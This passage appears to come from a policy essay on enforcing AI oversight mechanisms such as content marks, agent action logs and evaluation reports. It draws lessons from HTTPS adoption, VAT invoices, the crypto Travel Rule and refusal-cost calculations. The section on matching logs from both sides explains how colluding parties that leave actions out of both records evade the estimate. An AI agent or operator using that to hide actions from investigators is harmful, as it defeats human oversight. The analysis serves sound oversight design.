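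A competitor that earns €50,000 would not join at the same cost even if every customer insisted, because it would lose less by giving up the business. If free software cut the cost to €5,000, gatekeepers who account for just over 10% of its profit would be enough to make it join. Lowering the cost can do more than recruiting another gatekeeper, and it also keeps small companies in the market.

A gatekeeper can influence only the participants who depend on it. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, when a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000 a year. Merchants and banks adopted HTTPS widely, but s in the formula was zero for a site that took no card payments. Ozment and Schechter found fewer than 300,000 certificates in total, compared with 40 million registered .com names. Many of those names had no website, so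 the true gap was smaller. HTTPS became normal for other sites only later, after Let's Encrypt made certificates free and browsers began to label sites without them as not secure.

Each AI mechanism has plausible gatekeepers, and each has users who don't need them:

| Mechanism | Who could make it a condition | Where no gatekeeper exists |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on content | App stores for image apps, large platforms for uploads | A person who runs an open-weight model and shares the result in private messages |
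| Agent records | Payment firms for purchases, large websites for logins, insurers for companies that use agents | An agent that reads public pages or fills in anonymous forms |
| Evaluation reports | Clouds that host models, public buyers, insurers | A person who downloads the weights and runs the model at home |
| Compute reports | Chip makers and clouds as a condition of supply, lenders to data centres | A state-backed developer with its own chips, or a buyer of smuggled ones |

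Insurers and public buyers have less leverage than they may seem to, because a company that buys no insurance and sells nothing to governments loses nothing when they refuse to deal with it.

The gatekeeper also needs a reason to insist on compliance. A payment firm that has to refund fraudulent charges would benefit if agents had to prove what their users had authorised, but an app store that takes a share of an image app's sales would lose money by removing the app. Gatekeepers may accept minimal compliance, such as an email domain's policy of "none", so the condition should specify the information that verifiers need.

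### Matching records from both sides

When an agent acts, its operator and the service where it acted often each keep a record. If the operator logs 90% of actions and the services log 80%, independently of each other, both records exist for only 72% of actions, but at least one exists for 98%. An investigator who can work from either record can therefore trace many more actions than one who needs both.

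Comparing the logs also gives an estimate of how much is missing from both. Suppose an operator logs 900 actions, the receiving services log 800, and 720 appear in both sets of logs. The services have recorded 720 of the operator's 900 actions, or 80%. If they recorded 80% of all actions, their 800 entries imply a total of 1,000:

900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

The two sets of logs contain 980 different actions, so about 20 appear in neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

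The calculation assumes that the two logs miss actions independently. Suppose the operator and a service agree to leave another 100 actions out of both logs. The three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 1,000, although the true total is now 1,100 and the number of actions missing from both logs has risen from 20 to 120.

The estimate can also be too low without any collusion. Suppose agents take 500 actions on large websites, where each side logs 90%, and 500 on small ones, where each side logs 30%. Each side then has 600 entries, 450 of them match, and the formula gives a total of 800 instead of 1,000. Calculating separately for large and small sites gives the correct 500 for each. This works only if the investigator knows which differences matter.

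Lost identifiers cause the opposite error. If an intermediary replaces the identifier on 72 of the 720 matching actions, only 648 pairs still match, and the estimate rises to about 1,111. An investigator might then suspect the operator of hiding actions that both sides had recorded.

Matching requires little private information. Each side can submit a random identifier and a time for each action and keep the details, which investigators can request if an entry has no match. Someone still has to compare the lists, and the operator has to persuade or pay services to keep logs that don't benefit them.

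### Why businesses ask for invoices

Value-added tax gives the buyer a reason to want a record of the sale. Suppose a sawmill sells wood to a carpenter for €100 plus €20 tax, and the carpenter sells a table for €300 plus €60 tax. The sawmill pays the tax office €20. The carpenter owes €60 but can subtract the €20 paid on the wood if the sawmill has provided an invoice. The tax office can then compare what the two businesses reported.

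Hiding the sale of the wood would save the sawmill €20 but cost the carpenter a €20 deduction, so together they gain nothing unless the carpenter also hides the sale of the table. The table's buyer can't deduct the tax and may accept a lower price without a receipt, so the last sale is the easiest to hide.

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, used randomised experiments among more than 400,000 Chilean firms to test whether the paper trail between firms deters tax evasion. When the tax authority announced extra monitoring, firms changed their reported sales to other firms less than their reported sales to consumers. This suggests that the paper trail had already deterred some evasion.

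A government can also reward final buyers for asking for a record of the sale. São Paulo gave consumers tax rebates and lottery tickets for requesting receipts. Naritomi (2019) found in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* that firms' reported sales rose by at least 21% over four years, and that tax revenue rose by 9.3% after subtracting the rewards.

But firms may respond to matching by changing what they report on items the tax office can't match. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that when Ecuador's tax authority told firms that their income tax returns showed less revenue than other records did, the firms raised their reported revenue but also raised reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Total tax collection barely increased. Matched records can be false too, since a seller can issue a proper invoice, collect the tax and disappear without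 paying it.

AI oversight could use the same incentive. A payment firm could promise to refund an agent's mistaken purchase only if the shop kept a record with the agent's identifier. The shop would then want the identifier, much as the carpenter wants the invoice. An anonymous tip to a police website involves no such payment, so the police would need another reason to keep the record.

### The Travel Rule for crypto transfers

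Cryptocurrency regulators already use a rule that needs the firms at both ends of a transfer to take part. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering. Its *Travel Rule* requires crypto exchanges and similar firms to collect and keep information about the sender and recipient, and to send it to the firm at the other end.

Suppose Alice's exchange sends coins to Bob's exchange in another country. Alice's and Bob's names go through a separate messaging tool, so the coins can arrive even if the names don't. If Bob's country hasn't adopted the rule, his exchange may have no system for receiving the names and no duty to reply. FATF (2024) calls this the "sunrise issue" because the rule takes effect at different times in different countries, like sunrise.

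Adoption has grown quickly. FATF (2026) reports how many of the jurisdictions in its survey had passed a law:

| Year | Jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 39% |
| 2024 | 65 | 69% |
| 2025 | 85 | 73% |
| 2026 | 91 of 109 | 83% |

Another 11 were working on a law in 2026. But 55 of the 91 (60%) had not yet issued findings or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action specifically about the rule. FATF thinks this is partly because many of the laws are new.

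A transfer is covered only if both countries have the rule, so the share of transfers covered can be much lower than the share of countries that have it. If transfers took place between random pairs of the surveyed jurisdictions, both sides would have a law in about 70% of transfers, and both would have a regulator that had acted on the law in only about 11%.

Real transfers aren't random, and most probably involve a few large markets. The jurisdictions that FATF tracks most closely account for about 97% of the world's crypto market, according to FATF's July announcement (2026). But the survey omits countries that didn't answer. There were 58 in 2024, and FATF thought they probably had no law.

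Firms that follow the rule may lose business to competitors that don't. FATF acknowledged "potential competitive disadvantages" for these firms in a passage that Forkast.News quotes. Firms also told FATF in 2024 that weak enforcement gave the industry little incentive to comply, even in countries with a law.

Countries that have the rule take different approaches to foreign firms that may not follow it. FATF's 2024 survey gives these figures for the 65 jurisdictions that had a law at the time:

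| With which foreign firms domestic firms may deal | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Only licensed or registered firms that follow the Travel Rule | 15 |
| Only licensed or registered firms | 5 |
| Only firms licensed in particular places, firms that follow the rule, or both | 4 |
| Unlicensed firms too, if the domestic firm takes steps to reduce the risk | 12 |
| Any firm | 10 |

The other 19 fit none of these categories. Of the 80 jurisdictions that had the rule or were introducing it, 26 also gave their own firms time to adjust through a phase-in or grace period, for example by exempting smaller transfers at first.

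A domestic firm can follow such a policy only if it knows who it is dealing with. Research that FATF cites found that at least 34 jurisdictions regulated crypto firms but published no data on which ones they had licensed. Some messaging tools also work only among their own members. If Bob's exchange uses a different tool, Alice's exchange may mistake it for a private wallet, which has no company behind it. Bob's exchange could then appear to be a holdout even though it follows the rule.

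Governments can extend their influence over foreign firms by controlling access to their own markets. By 2026, 39 of 114 jurisdictions with licensing or registration requirements also applied them to some firms based elsewhere. Enforcement is difficult because offshore firms move between countries and sometimes hide where their users are.

Banning the firms doesn't solve this problem. The share of surveyed jurisdictions with a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026, but FATF reported in 2024 that some offshore firms kept serving customers in countries with bans. A ban can leave a regulator with fewer licensed firms to question while the transfers continue.

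### Choosing what to do with an unmarked item

The Travel Rule survey includes most of the possible responses to missing information. A verifier can refuse an incomplete item, accept it with restrictions, delay it for a check, or accept it and count such cases.

Ozment and Schechter point out that a receiver loses the main benefit of signatures if it accepts unsigned messages, but loses contact with everyone who hasn't started signing if it refuses them.

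Let q be the probability that an unmarked item is harmful, H the harm if the verifier accepts it, and W the cost of wrongly refusing an honest one. Refusing is better than accepting when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × W, or equivalently when

q > W / (W + H)

Suppose a payment firm receives unsigned orders from AI agents. Accepting a fraudulent order costs €500 and refusing an honest one costs €20, so refusing is better once more than about 4% of unsigned orders are fraudulent. Suppose also that a delay stops 60% of frauds and costs €1 per honest order, while a spending limit reduces the loss from each fraud to €100 and costs €3 per honest order. With 100 fraudulent orders, the total costs are:

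| Response | 9,900 honest unsigned orders | 900 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and count | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Delay | €29,900 | €20,900 | €20,100 |
| Restrict | €39,700 | €12,700 | €10,300 |
| Refuse | €198,000 | €18,000 | €2,000 |

With these invented costs, the firm should start by delaying unsigned orders, restrict them once fewer than 5,000 honest orders arrive unsigned, and refuse them only when that number falls below about 590. Accepting and counting them is never the cheapest response here, but the firm needs the counts to know when to change its policy.

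Refusing too early can also damage the scheme. Dawkins observes that early users tend to switch off a new feature that causes them severe problems, and that persuading them to switch it back on can take years or decades. Staged deadlines, such as Chrome's for certificates, reduce this risk.

Publishing a list of participants makes it easier for receivers to decide whether to accept an unsigned message. If a sender has announced that it signs everything, a receiver can refuse unsigned messages in that sender's name and still accept them from others. Ozment and Schechter suggested that domain owners make this announcement through a signed version of the internet's address directory. A DMARC policy of "reject" has a similar purpose, though legitimate messages can lose their signatures when they pass through mailing lists.

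The same approach could work for agents. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, so a shop could refuse an unsigned request identified as coming from it and still accept other visitors. But this works only if an item has a stated source. An unmarked image usually doesn't, so a platform can't tell whether it came from a company that marks all its images.

### Who bears the cost of refusal

The total costs in the payment example don't show who pays them. At 900 honest unsigned orders, refusing costs less than accepting, but the entire €18,000 falls on customers and companies that did nothing wrong. Those customers and companies are likely to include small developers that can't afford the software and people who avoid identifying themselves for their own safety.

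Exempting some participants protects them, but attackers can exploit the exemption. Thaler warns that while an old and a new system run side by side, attackers can choose the weaker one or pretend not to understand the stronger one. If small developers' agents don't have to sign, a fraudster can pose as a small developer. Limiting what unsigned agents can do, for example to purchases below €50, protects small developers better than refusing their agents and gives fraudsters less opportunity than a full exemption would.

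Refusal also gives gatekeepers power they can use for other purposes. A platform that decides which signatures count could favour its own AI tools. Published criteria, a right of appeal and more than one approved way to comply would limit that power. Protecting privacy also requires limits. Under the Travel Rule, Alice's exchange has to send personal information to a company she didn't choose, so it first has to check that the company can keep the information confidential.

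Failing open also harms people, and they are often easier to overlook because nobody refused them anything. The right balance depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A payment firm can refund a fraudulent order, so it can accept some unsigned ones. A host that accepts a powerful new model without an evaluation report can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. If a wrongly delayed release costs €1 million and a dangerous one would cause €10 billion of harm, the host should wait for the report even if the chance of danger is only one in 5,000.
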